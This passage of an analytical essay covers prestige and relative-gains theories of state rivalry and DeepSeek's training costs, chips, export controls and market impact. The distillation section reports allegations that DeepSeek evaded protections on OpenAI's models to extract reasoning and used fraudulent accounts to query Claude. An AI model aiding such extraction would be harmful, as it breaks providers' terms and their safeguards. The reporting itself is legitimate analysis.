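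The American evidence is stronger because officials wrote down their reasons and Kennedy recorded some of his meetings. The Ming court's records have not survived, so Musgrave and Nexon infer the emperor's motives from the size and timing of the voyages. If the expeditions served Yongle's needs as a usurper, one would expect his successors to stop them. His son did cancel them, but his grandson, whose claim to the throne was sound, sent out a seventh. Musgrave and Nexon suggest that it may have been meant only to take foreign envoys home.

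Musgrave and Nexon also compare only rulers who launched a great symbolic project. Their cases show that the same motive can operate in two very different societies, but not how often a leader with a similar problem decides to do nothing.

### Uncertain and undeserved rank

Barnhart borrows the idea that status matters most when rank is ambiguous from William Wohlforth, a scholar of great-power politics. Two countries with similar resources can each plausibly claim to be ahead, so a single conspicuous event carries more weight. After Sputnik, the American defence secretary felt he had to "tote up" the two sides' assets because each was stronger in some respects.

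Wohlforth developed his theory to explain wars between great powers, and he expects more wars over status when there are several great powers than when there are one or two. The space race was between two powers that never fought each other directly, so it fits his idea about ambiguity but doesn't test his main prediction. Barnhart qualifies the idea, suggesting that uncertainty about who has more prestige may discourage a race and that countries spend most when they are certain they have lost prestige. The two views are compatible if the countries rank close together overall but the challenger's achievement is beyond dispute.

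Renshon examines a different source of conflict, the gap between the status a country receives and the status it thinks it deserves. He argues that a country compares itself with a small group of peers, not the whole world, and may start a conflict to change their minds if it thinks they rank it too low. He sees this as a calculated choice rather than blind frustration, because other governments revise their view of a country's rank only after a large public event, such as a military victory.

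To test this, he estimated each state's status from the diplomatic missions it received, giving more weight to those from high-status countries, and compared it with the state's material power. States with less status than their power seemed to warrant were more likely to start military disputes of every intensity, from crises to wars. They also tended to choose opponents with less power but more status. Earlier, less systematic studies had disagreed, with some linking such gaps to conflict and others finding no link or the opposite one.

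His measure is indirect, because governments also place embassies for reasons such as trade and distance. A statistical association could also reflect some other cause. Renshon therefore added historical cases and experiments, including a game about war and peace played for real money. The players included political and military leaders attending a course at Harvard. People made to worry about losing status were more willing to keep investing in a failing course of action, although those who felt powerful were less affected.

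That experiment offers some support for Barnhart's claim about overspending, because it separates fear for one's status from the other pressures on a president. But cabinets may not behave like individuals in a game. Renshon's evidence on states also concerns the decision to fight, so it is little help in predicting how a country will respond to a rival's technology.

Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko, who have studied Russia and China in particular, draw on social identity theory, a psychological account of how people take pride in their groups. In their view, a lower-ranked state can imitate the leading countries to join them or compete for their position. It can also seek recognition for something else, as when a country with a weak army presents itself as a moral leader.

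Their categories are more useful for describing what a state has done than for predicting what it will do. A new space programme could be a bid to join the leading countries or to beat them. Renshon points out that scholars have struggled to test the approach because it is hard to say in advance which strategy a state will choose.

Larson and Shevchenko conclude that the United States should offer Russia and China more status in return for cooperation. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of modern international relations theory, proposed much the same half a century earlier and called such offers "status bribes". If a rival mainly wants recognition, a concession as small as a seat at an important negotiation might win its restraint, but it would do much less to restrain a rival that feared attack.

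### The arithmetic of relative gains

Joseph Grieco, a political scientist in the realist tradition, which emphasises competition for power, put the concern about relative gains into a formula in 1988. Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on his article, gives it as:

U = V − k(W − V)

U is the overall value a state places on an outcome, V is its own payoff, W is its rival's payoff, and k is the weight it puts on the gap between the two payoffs. If k is zero, the state cares only about its own payoff.

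Suppose a deal would give one country 4 and its rival 6, while without a deal each would get 3. If k is the weight a country puts on the gap between its own gains and its rival's, the deal is worth 4 − 2k to the first country, and no deal is worth 3. The first country accepts at k = 0, is indifferent at k = 0.5, and refuses above that, even though the deal would make it richer. Its rival would accept at any value of k. If the rival gave up one unit, so that each received 5, the first country would also accept at any value of k. Concern about relative gains therefore makes agreement depend on how the benefits are divided, but it does not rule out every agreement.

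The same arithmetic applies to a rival's success even when the countries have made no deal. For example, both countries might start with 3, and the rival might then make a discovery that raises its own payoff to 6 and, because others can copy part of it, the first country's to 4. Both countries gain, but if the first country's k is above 0.5, it would rather the discovery had never happened.

Grieco expects k to be above zero because a partner that gains more today may turn the difference into military or bargaining power later. This concern differs from a wish for status, where a state values being ahead for its own sake or for the deference it brings.

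Duncan Snidal considered this argument too broad in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991). He agreed that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states. They can help produce a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. But he argued that relative gains matter much less when the situation is not already a prisoner's dilemma, and less still with more than two competitors.

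The number of countries also matters. If a third country stays outside the deal and keeps its 3, and the first country compares itself with the average of its rivals, that average is 4.5. The gap shrinks from 2 to 0.5, and the first country will accept the deal as long as k is below 2. With two outsiders the gap disappears, because the deal makes the first country lose ground to its partner but gain ground on the outsiders.

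Robert Powell objected that concern about relative gains comes from a state's circumstances, in particular the threat of force, whereas Grieco's formula makes it part of what the state wants. In Powell's model, states care only about their own payoffs, but a state that gains more now may be able to use the advantage to attack later. This danger can prevent cooperation when the losses from fighting would be low enough to make war a real option. When they would be too high for war to be worth starting, a rival's larger gain does little harm and cooperation becomes possible again.

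Grieco, Powell and Snidal continued the argument in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco argued that Snidal had chosen assumptions that avoided the realist case, and that Powell had overlooked other reasons to worry about a partner's gains. Snidal responded with a further proof that his result about the number of states did not depend on the assumptions Grieco had objected to.

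Snidal's result may be less reliable for agreements that also benefit outsiders. According to a research proposal summarised on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, it fails for public goods, which nobody can be prevented from enjoying. That is the applicant's own claim, but the example suggests how it could happen. If the outsider also ends up with 6 without joining, the average rival has 6 again, and the first country again refuses whenever k exceeds 0.5. An agreement to limit a dangerous technology could have this problem, because countries that did not sign would share in the safety without accepting the limits.

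Restraint between the United States and China depends largely on whether their governments think other countries matter. If each measures itself only against the other, additional countries make no difference and Grieco's original case applies. Powell's condition is just as important, because a government is more alarmed by a gap in AI if it thinks its rival could turn that gap into a military advantage.

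### Telling the motives apart

Security, prestige and relative gains are easy to distinguish in theory, but they often motivate the same act. A country that builds a bigger rocket may want to deliver warheads, impress the world, deny a rival the lead, or do all three. Prestige can also be a means to security. Lyndon Johnson argued that other countries would align with whichever power they believed to be the leader. If he was right, a moon landing could help hold an alliance together.

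Musgrave and Nexon try to separate the explanations by stating in advance what each predicts. They ask whether leaders thought the direct military or economic benefits justified the expense. If so, that counts strongly against the symbolic explanation. They also ask whether the government diverted resources from its armed forces or its economy to pay for the project, which would be very odd for a government worried mainly about attack. They give less weight to whether the project stopped once the crisis of leadership had passed.

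This test works well for ruling out a direct military purpose, but less well for showing that leaders wanted prestige for its own sake. Musgrave and Nexon say that Kennedy saw losing the contest in space as a danger to American leadership and security. The test would give the same result for a president who loved being first and for one who thought he would lose allies if the United States appeared to be behind.

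The CIA's reconnaissance satellites could reduce the risk of a surprise attack, but they could not impress anyone because they were secret. The moon programme could, but it could not reduce that risk. The US government pursued both at the same time, so it makes more sense to ask why it ran each programme than to look for a single national motive.

Another test of motive is whether a substitute would have satisfied the government. Kennedy's remark about seawater suggests a motive beyond security, because desalination could not have protected anyone from a missile. A government's reaction to an ally's achievement would also help identify its motive. A government concerned with security should be pleased or indifferent, while one concerned with prestige may still feel overtaken, as Britain might if France did something first.

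A concern for relative gains is harder to isolate from security motives, because a government that fears attack also has good reason to hold an adversary back. The clearest sign of it would be a government refusing to let a rival profit from something with no plausible military use, but few advanced technologies have none.

Private records are usually better evidence of leaders' motives than speeches are. A president asking for money in public will choose whatever reason he thinks voters will accept, whereas Kennedy had little to gain from telling NASA's leaders that space did not interest him. But officials also exaggerate in private to win arguments with each other. Private records generally take decades to emerge, so the evidence on recent AI decisions is mostly public statements and what governments chose to fund, publicise or restrict.

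## What DeepSeek's achievement was: cost, chips and distillation

A country can win prestige for an achievement that people misunderstand, and many people misunderstood what DeepSeek's model cost. DeepSeek claimed only that the final training of its V3 model had used about $5.6 million worth of chip time, but headlines in January 2025 reported that a Chinese company had built a leading AI model for about $6 million. American critics later disputed whether DeepSeek had obtained its chips lawfully and whether it had copied its model from American ones.

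### What the price covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* multiplies the number of hours DeepSeek's chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. A revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, which *Nature* published later in 2025, uses the same price for R1.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: adapting the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
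| V3: final training as an assistant | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

R1 was built on the base version of V3, so its $294,000 is in addition to the earlier sum, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out. The total is about $5.9 million.

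The dollar figures are notional, because DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. At a rental price of $4 per chip-hour, the estimated cost of V3 would be $11.2 million, even though DeepSeek had trained it just as efficiently. Chip-hours are a better measure of DeepSeek's achievement.

DeepSeek's published figures also look plausible. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. For V3 that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in 2,664,000 chip-hours, each H800 had to perform about 340 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of its advertised maximum for 16-bit arithmetic. Well-run training often reaches that rate. This check relies on DeepSeek's own token count, so it shows only that the published numbers are consistent with each other.

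DeepSeek excluded experiments from the V3 figure, including ablations, in which developers change or remove one part of a model to see what that part contributes. The figure is based on a rental price for chips, so it also leaves out wages and data collection. DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning by training it on the outputs of an early model from the R1 series, and the 5,000 chip-hours for V3's final training can hardly include the computing used to make that model.

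The R1 figure is similarly incomplete. It excludes DeepSeek's first experiments, which tried its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model using Nvidia's A100 chips.

Before DeepSeek published the R1 figure, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Debates*, a post by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that the company had kept quiet because the true number would reveal how many chips it owned. The figure DeepSeek later gave implies that 512 chips, a quarter of the cluster that trained V3, ran for less than 12 days. If the figure is accurate, the final runs were too small to reveal a hidden stock of chips, although the experiments before them may have used many more.

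### How DeepSeek saved computation

The largest saving probably came from a design called mixture of experts. Much of a language model's computation happens in blocks that process one token at a time. A mixture-of-experts model splits these blocks into many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. In V3, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a router chooses 8 of 256 experts for each token, while shared experts process every token, so V3 uses only about 5.5 per cent of its parameters for each token. A conventional model of the same size would need about 18 times as much computation per token, but a smaller conventional model could perform as well as V3, so the actual saving is less than that.

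Google's researchers and the French company Mistral had already built models of this kind. DeepSeek contributed a better way to spread work evenly among the experts. If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse because training then has to balance two aims.

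DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustment that affects only whether the router chooses it. After each training step, the software slightly lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. Suppose the router has one place left to fill for a token, and a busy expert scores 0.60 while an idle one scores 0.55. Once their adjustments reach −0.04 and +0.04, the scores become 0.56 and 0.59, so the router chooses the idle expert. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

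DeepSeek also reduced the memory its models need. When a model predicts the next token, a mechanism called attention weighs the tokens that came before. To avoid repeating work, the model stores two sets of numbers for each earlier token, so the memory it needs grows with the length of the conversation. DeepSeek's version compresses both sets into one much shorter list and reconstructs what it needs from that. Patel and colleagues put the reduction at about 93 per cent compared with standard attention. DeepSeek invented this method, but had already published it with V2 in May 2024, eight months before the market fell. The method mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run, so it explains DeepSeek's low prices better than its low training cost.

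V3's training also used low-precision arithmetic. Developers commonly store each number in 16 bits, but DeepSeek did most of the heavy multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed and saves memory. However, 8 bits can represent only 256 values, and one very large number in a group can force the small ones to round to zero. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, so that an extreme value would affect only its own group. It also moved running totals to a more precise format at regular intervals and kept sensitive parts of the model, including attention, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the error that training tries to reduce stayed within 0.25 per cent of its value under 16-bit training.

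DeepSeek claimed to be the first to show that 8-bit training worked on an extremely large model. Patel and colleagues replied that leading American laboratories had used it for some time. Both could be right. Those laboratories publish little about their training, so DeepSeek may have been the first to demonstrate the method publicly.

Some of the engineering responded directly to export controls. The H800 computes as fast as the H100, the chip it replaced in China, but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. This is a serious handicap for a mixture-of-experts model, which constantly sends tokens to experts on other machines. DeepSeek found that its chips would otherwise spend about as much time communicating as computing. Its engineers rearranged the work so that chips processed one batch while exchanging data for another, and they limited each token to four machines. They reported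 that this avoided nearly all of the delay.

For R1, DeepSeek also made reinforcement learning cheaper. A common method trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how good an answer will turn out to be. DeepSeek's alternative, group relative policy optimisation, dispenses with the second model and compares answers with each other. For each question, R1-Zero produced 16 answers, and the training program gave each one a score:

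A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r is the answer's reward, and A determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. To simplify, suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each correct answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 are correct, A is zero for every answer, and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

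During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. DeepSeek researchers had introduced the algorithm in 2024, but R1-Zero was the first published demonstration that rewards alone could produce such an improvement.

Patel and colleagues thought the advances in V3 were real, and expected Western laboratories to copy anything DeepSeek published almost as soon as it appeared. DeepSeek's openness therefore helped its reputation but shortened any technical lead it had.

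### A cheap run on an expensive stock of chips

SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that paid for it, shared about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. It estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus $944 million to operate. It compared the widely quoted $6 million figure to a single item on a product's bill of materials that people had mistaken for the cost of the whole product.

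The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. DeepSeek's is the price of renting 2,048 chips for about two months, whereas SemiAnalysis's is the cost of owning every chip the group had. At SemiAnalysis's average of $32,000 per chip, even the 2,048 used for V3 would have cost about $65 million to buy, nearly 12 times the price of the run. If all 50,000 chips had been H800s working together, they could have trained V3 in under two and a half days and been available the rest of the time for experiments, serving users and High-Flyer's trading.

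SemiAnalysis wrote "we believe" before many of its estimates and kept the detailed analysis behind them in a paid product. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates*, a summary of the same post, gives the server cost as $1.3 billion, so the estimate may have changed after publication. SemiAnalysis was more confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. Even $500 million is about 90 times the cost of the V3 run.

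A fair comparison with American companies is between the costs of individual training runs. Patel and colleagues put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at tens of millions of dollars, which would make V3 about 2 to 18 times cheaper. But *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeated a claim that V3 had cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models, which would put those at about $280 million each.

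Some of that difference was to be expected, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year. Patel and colleagues cited estimates that it falls fourfold a year, and one from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that it falls tenfold. V3 appeared seven months after GPT-4o, one of the models it matched. In that time, the fourfold rate would cut the cost by a little more than half, and the tenfold rate by almost three-quarters. V3 may therefore have been roughly on the existing trend or well ahead of it, depending on what its American rivals really cost. Patel and colleagues still credited DeepSeek with being the first to offer this much ability at so low a cost.

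Both the cost of training V3 and DeepSeek's total resources matter for the "Sputnik" claim. V3 showed that a skilled company could train a strong model with about 2,000 weakened chips. But DeepSeek developed its methods with far greater resources, so V3 did not show that a company with only 2,000 chips and $6 million could have developed them.

### Which chips DeepSeek had

American export rules changed several times while DeepSeek was acquiring hardware, so whether a purchase was legal depends on its date as well as on the chip.

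| Nvidia chip | Sale to China | What DeepSeek is said to have |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Barred from October 2022 | 10,000, which High-Flyer bought in 2021, according to Patel and colleagues |
| H100 | Barred from October 2022 | About 10,000, according to Patel and colleagues |
| H800 | Allowed until October 2023 | At least 2,048 by DeepSeek's account, and about 10,000 according to Patel and colleagues |
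| H20 | Allowed until new restrictions in April 2025 | Most of the remaining 30,000 or so, if the estimate of 50,000 is right |

DeepSeek reported training both V3 and R1 on H800s. Nvidia said DeepSeek had received the chips used for R1 before the restrictions took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. The H20 is much slower at computation than the H100, but it has more memory and faster memory access, which makes it useful for running finished models.

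The H100s are therefore the most serious part of the dispute. In June 2025, American officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of them after the controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. CTV News, which carried the Reuters report, added that DeepSeek first acknowledged owning A100s in its supplement to the Nature paper. This does not support the officials' claim, because A100s bought in 2021 were legal.

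The officials published no purchase records. SemiAnalysis's estimate is not independent proof of smuggling either, because "access" to H100s could include renting them in another country. Patel and colleagues attributed the size of DeepSeek's cluster to slow export controls, which would mean DeepSeek bought many of its chips while they were still legal.

The most detailed official accusation came from the House Select Committee on China, a bipartisan committee of Congress that investigates competition with the Chinese government. In *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published on 16 April 2025, the committee called the company "a profound threat to our nation's security". It found that DeepSeek's app sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure linked to a Chinese military company and secretly altered answers to suit the Chinese Communist Party. It also found that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used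 unlawful distillation to build its model and had "reportedly" used tens of thousands of restricted chips.

The finding about data relied on the security firm Feroot, which had traced a connection to the state-owned operator China Mobile (Claims Journal, 2025). The finding about censorship is plausible, but the committee stated it carelessly. In its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the committee said that DeepSeek manipulated more than 85 per cent of its responses to suppress material on democracy, Taiwan, Hong Kong and human rights. That figure can only apply to questions on such subjects, since most users ask about other things.

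The committee's summary described DeepSeek's chips as "currently restricted" from export to China. In April 2025 that description fitted H800s and H20s, which DeepSeek could have bought legally before they were restricted. The press release added that DeepSeek had reportedly used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, which "may" have reached it in breach of the controls. The committee may have relied on SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 Hopper chips and 10,000 A100s, which also adds up to 60,000.

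Nine days later, the committee wrote without its earlier caution in a weekly newsletter, *The Select* (2025), that Nvidia's chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek through shell companies and other intermediaries. Yet it was still looking for evidence. According to CTech, an Israeli technology news site, it had asked Nvidia to name every customer in 11 Asian countries that had bought at least 499 AI chips since 2020.

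The House Select Committee on China later obtained documents from Nvidia. In January 2026 its chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to the commerce secretary that the documents showed Nvidia giving DeepSeek technical support, and that the Chinese military had later used DeepSeek's model. The committee quoted Nvidia's explanation that the relationship was meant to improve its products and strengthen the market around them. Chip designers normally help large customers use their chips well, so the support is not evidence of smuggling. It does suggest that American engineers, as well as DeepSeek's own, contributed to DeepSeek's efficiency.

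DeepSeek would not have needed smuggled chips for the published training runs, because 2,048 lawful H800s were enough for both V3 and R1. Smuggled chips could have helped with the research behind those models or with serving DeepSeek's users. If the allegation is true, some chips got past the export controls, but V3 could still have been as cheap to train as DeepSeek claimed.

### How distillation works

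The accusation of distillation is more damaging to DeepSeek's reputation, because it concerns whether the company's own methods produced R1's ability.

DeepSeek openly distilled its own R1 into smaller Chinese and American models. It used R1 and V3 to produce about 800,000 worked answers, roughly three-quarters of them involving reasoning, and trained the smaller models to reproduce them. The smallest had only 1.5 billion parameters.

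Distillation is cheap because a written solution contains a lot of information. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens and receive a single score at the end, whereas in distillation every token of the stronger model's answer is a training target. The weaker model does not have to find good reasoning by trial and error, because the stronger model's developers have already paid for that search.

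A developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's answers and use the grades as rewards for reinforcement learning. This method doesn't require copying the stronger model's text, so it would be harder to detect by looking for that model's phrases in the finished product.

Distillation is not improper in itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described it as a legitimate and widely used method, which leading companies apply to their own models to make cheaper versions. The complaint is that DeepSeek used other companies' models without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models from their outputs. Breaking such terms is a breach of contract, not theft, and the committee went further than the evidence it summarised when it used the words "unlawful" and "stealing".

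### The evidence that DeepSeek distilled American models

The revised *DeepSeek-R1* states that V3's base model learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that V3 might have acquired knowledge from those models indirectly, but denied deliberately adding their output during the last phase of the base model's training. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek also stated that R1's success had not depended on its rivals' output.

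The admission is real but limited, because any company that has collected text from the web since ChatGPT appeared, including American companies, is likely to have picked up some of its answers. Collecting answers this way could also explain some similarities between DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's, so similar phrasing is weak evidence of deliberate copying. Records of who sent questions to OpenAI's models would be much stronger evidence.

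OpenAI has those records. It began raising concerns privately shortly after R1's release, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2026). Patel and colleagues, writing in the same month as the release, also said that some of DeepSeek's training data seemed to come from OpenAI's models, but they did not explain why they thought so.

The Select Committee's finding three months later relied heavily on testimony from OpenAI. According to CTech, the committee wrote that DeepSeek employees had got around protections in OpenAI's models to extract their reasoning. If that is true, the copying was deliberate. The claim is plausible because OpenAI did not show customers o1's full reasoning, and a competitor would have had good reason to want it. But DeepSeek had just embarrassed OpenAI, the committee was already hostile to DeepSeek, and outsiders could not examine OpenAI's records.

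The two parties on the committee presented the finding slightly differently. The Republican chairman's press release stated that DeepSeek "was trained using material unlawfully obtained from U.S. AI models". The Democrats wrote in their own release, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), that this was likely, which is closer to the report's wording, "highly likely".

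OpenAI raised the subject again in a memo to the same committee on 12 February 2026. Seetharaman and Arámburo (2026), in *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models*, quoted OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. OpenAI said it had detected new and disguised methods of getting around its defences, and it was now partly concerned about the models DeepSeek was preparing to release. Such conduct would make the earlier allegation more believable, but would not show how DeepSeek had trained R1.

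Anthropic gave more detail 11 days later. It accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The Hacker News (2026) put DeepSeek's share at just over 150,000 exchanges, less than 1 per cent of the total, compared with more than 3.4 million for Moonshot.

A small number of exchanges can still be useful, and 150,000 is a little under a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used in one stage of training R1. VentureBeat reported that DeepSeek designed some of its requests to make Claude grade answers, which could have provided rewards for reinforcement learning. In others, it asked Claude to rewrite politically sensitive questions in a form that would pass Chinese censorship. That would be an odd request from an ordinary customer, and it suggests that a Chinese developer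 was preparing a model for release.

Anthropic based its accusation on internet addresses, details of the requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same users on their systems. This is better evidence than a resemblance between two models' answers, and a second company had now made a similar charge. The accusation is credible, but nobody independent has confirmed it. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and it did not name the companies that supported its account.

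Later statements added little independent evidence. In April 2026, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, told the Select Committee that DeepSeek had probably used unlawful distillation "to create R1 from OpenAI models". He cited the committee's 2025 report, which had relied on OpenAI's testimony. The same month, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China and others of distillation on an industrial scale. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, he argued that distillation let foreign companies release products that seemed comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost.

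No one has proved how much of R1's ability came from American models. The best evidence against a large share is R1-Zero, whose mathematics score rose by more than 60 percentage points without any worked examples of reasoning. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, R1-Zero improved through trial and error with automatic marking. The published method could not have worked so well if R1 had merely memorised another model's solutions.

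This defence has two problems. First, DeepSeek acknowledged that its base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including many examples of reasoning, and some of the web text in its training data came from OpenAI's models. This may have made the base model easier to train. Second, DeepSeek described how it produced the readable examples it used to start training R1, but outsiders cannot check whether any came from a rival without seeing the training data.

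If DeepSeek relied significantly on distilling American models, OpenAI and its investors paid for part of the research behind R1, and $5.9 million understates the cost of reaching that level from scratch. Distillation could let a company follow the leaders cheaply, but overtaking them this way would be much harder because the company would need a stronger model to learn from.

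## Why R1 caused a shock when other Chinese models did not

Investors did not visibly react when DeepSeek published its $5.576 million training figure with V3 in late December 2024. Nvidia's shares closed at a record high on 6 January 2025. On Friday 24 January, four days after R1's release, they were still above their pre-release price, but they fell sharply the following Monday.

In April 2026 DeepSeek previewed V4, a far stronger model than R1, without causing a similar shock. In July, after the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, share prices fell in Asia and the United States, and the press wrote of another "DeepSeek moment". Something other than the quality of the models must have made the difference.

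### The fall of 27 January 2025

Nvidia's share price fell that day from $142.62 to $118.42, or 17 per cent. News reports put the loss of market value at between $589 billion and $593 billion. The higher figure is more accurate, because Nvidia had about 24.49 billion shares and each lost $24.20. Siegler (2026) wrote in *DeepSought* a year later that the loss was still the largest of its kind on record.

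The selling spread to companies that did not build models. *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) reports that by mid-afternoon the chip designer Broadcom had lost more than 19 per cent and Oracle, a partner in Stargate, about 15 per cent. Among electricity companies, Constellation fell by 20 per cent and Vistra by more than a quarter. Both had soared in 2024, when investors bet that data centres would need huge amounts of power.

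Nvidia regained some of the value it had lost the next day and most of it within a couple of weeks, though Siegler thought the shares stayed depressed until the summer. By the end of the year, Nvidia had become the first company worth $5 trillion.

American technology companies did not cut their spending either. In early February Alphabet, Google's parent company, forecast that it would invest about $75 billion in 2025, up from about $53 billion in 2024. Amazon announced plans to invest about $100 billion. By October Alphabet had raised its forecast to more than $90 billion.

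### Why cheaper models might need more chips

The number of chips the industry needs depends on how much people use AI and how much computation each use takes. Investors who sold on 27 January were thinking about computation per use. If DeepSeek's methods cut that by 90% and people used AI no more than before, the industry would need only a tenth as many chips.

But people use more of something when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with elasticity, e, which describes how strongly use responds to price. If the price of AI moves in line with the computation each use takes, c, then:

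chips needed ∝ c^(1 − e)

Suppose c falls to a tenth of its former level. If e is 0.5, the industry needs about a third as many chips as before. If e is 1, it needs the same number, and if e is 1.5, it needs more than three times as many. The last case is an example of the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

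Training is slightly different because developers compete to have the best model. A company that learns to train more cheaply can spend the same money on a better model, and it has little reason to save the difference unless extra computation has stopped bringing useful improvements.

Albergotti thought investors had misunderstood this. He argued that researchers had been making models more efficient since ChatGPT appeared, and that customers, especially programmers, still wanted more AI than anyone could supply. He also expected the main competition to move from training models to running them. Reasoning models like R1 add to the demand for computing power because they generate thousands of tokens before they answer.

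The later growth in spending fits his argument but does not prove that cheaper models caused the growth. Companies also kept building because they feared falling behind each other. Nvidia could have lost business even in a growing market if developers had found that other companies' chips were good enough. DeepSeek's results were little evidence that they were, since it had trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia's H800s.

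### V4 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek compared V4 with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models only about two months older. V4 did not lead in anything the public was likely to notice. There is no sign that it caused a market shock on the scale of January 2025, and commentators looking for a precedent for K3 pointed to R1, released 18 months earlier.

K3 was easier to notice. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3, and Moonshot called it the world's largest open-weight model. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that it was the first Chinese model to top the coding leaderboard of Arena, a site that ranks models. K3 also reached third place on the testing company Artificial Analysis's general index, though The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that it had fallen to ninth by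 mid-September.

Moonshot did not claim to have overtaken anyone. It conceded that K3 was slightly behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as dpa-AFX's *Chinas neuer KI-Riese Moonshot AI fordert US-Dominanz heraus* (2026) noted. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, by the count of scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

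Markets fell on 17 July, the day after Kimi K3's release. An index of Asian chipmakers lost more than 6 per cent and SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, lost about 9 per cent, according to Vedomosti's *Китайская модель Kimi K3 обрушила акции мировых ИИ-компаний* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Nvidia had fallen 3.4 per cent when Lenta.ru's *Новая китайская ИИ-модель обвалила котировки крупнейших мировых компаний* (2026) appeared, and the drop meant it was no longer the world's most valuable company.

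| Release | Against the best American models | Visibility | Market | Political response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3, December 2024 | Close to GPT-4o by its own tests, but without o1's long reasoning | Mainly specialists | Nvidia at a record high within two weeks | Little beyond Lehane's comparison with Sputnik |
| R1, January 2025 | Level with o1 by its own tests | Top of Apple's American App Store | Nvidia down 17 per cent | Trump's "wake-up call" and a congressional investigation |
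| V4, April 2026 | About eight months behind in American government tests | Mainly specialists and developers | No comparable fall | An official evaluation |
| K3, July 2026 | Slightly behind by its developer's account | First Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard | Nvidia down 3.4 per cent during trading | A White House adviser's argument against regulation, and an official evaluation |

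### How far behind the models were

Developers choose which results to publish, so outside tests are a better guide to the gap. Testers usually express this gap as a lag, meaning how long ago the leading models first performed as well. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put V4's lag at about eight months.

CAISI's method treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The probability that a model solves a task is:

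p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here e is the usual mathematical constant, θ is the model's ability and δ is the difficulty of the task. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and converts the abilities into scores. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A difference of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 14. GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of tasks that V4 had an even chance of solving.

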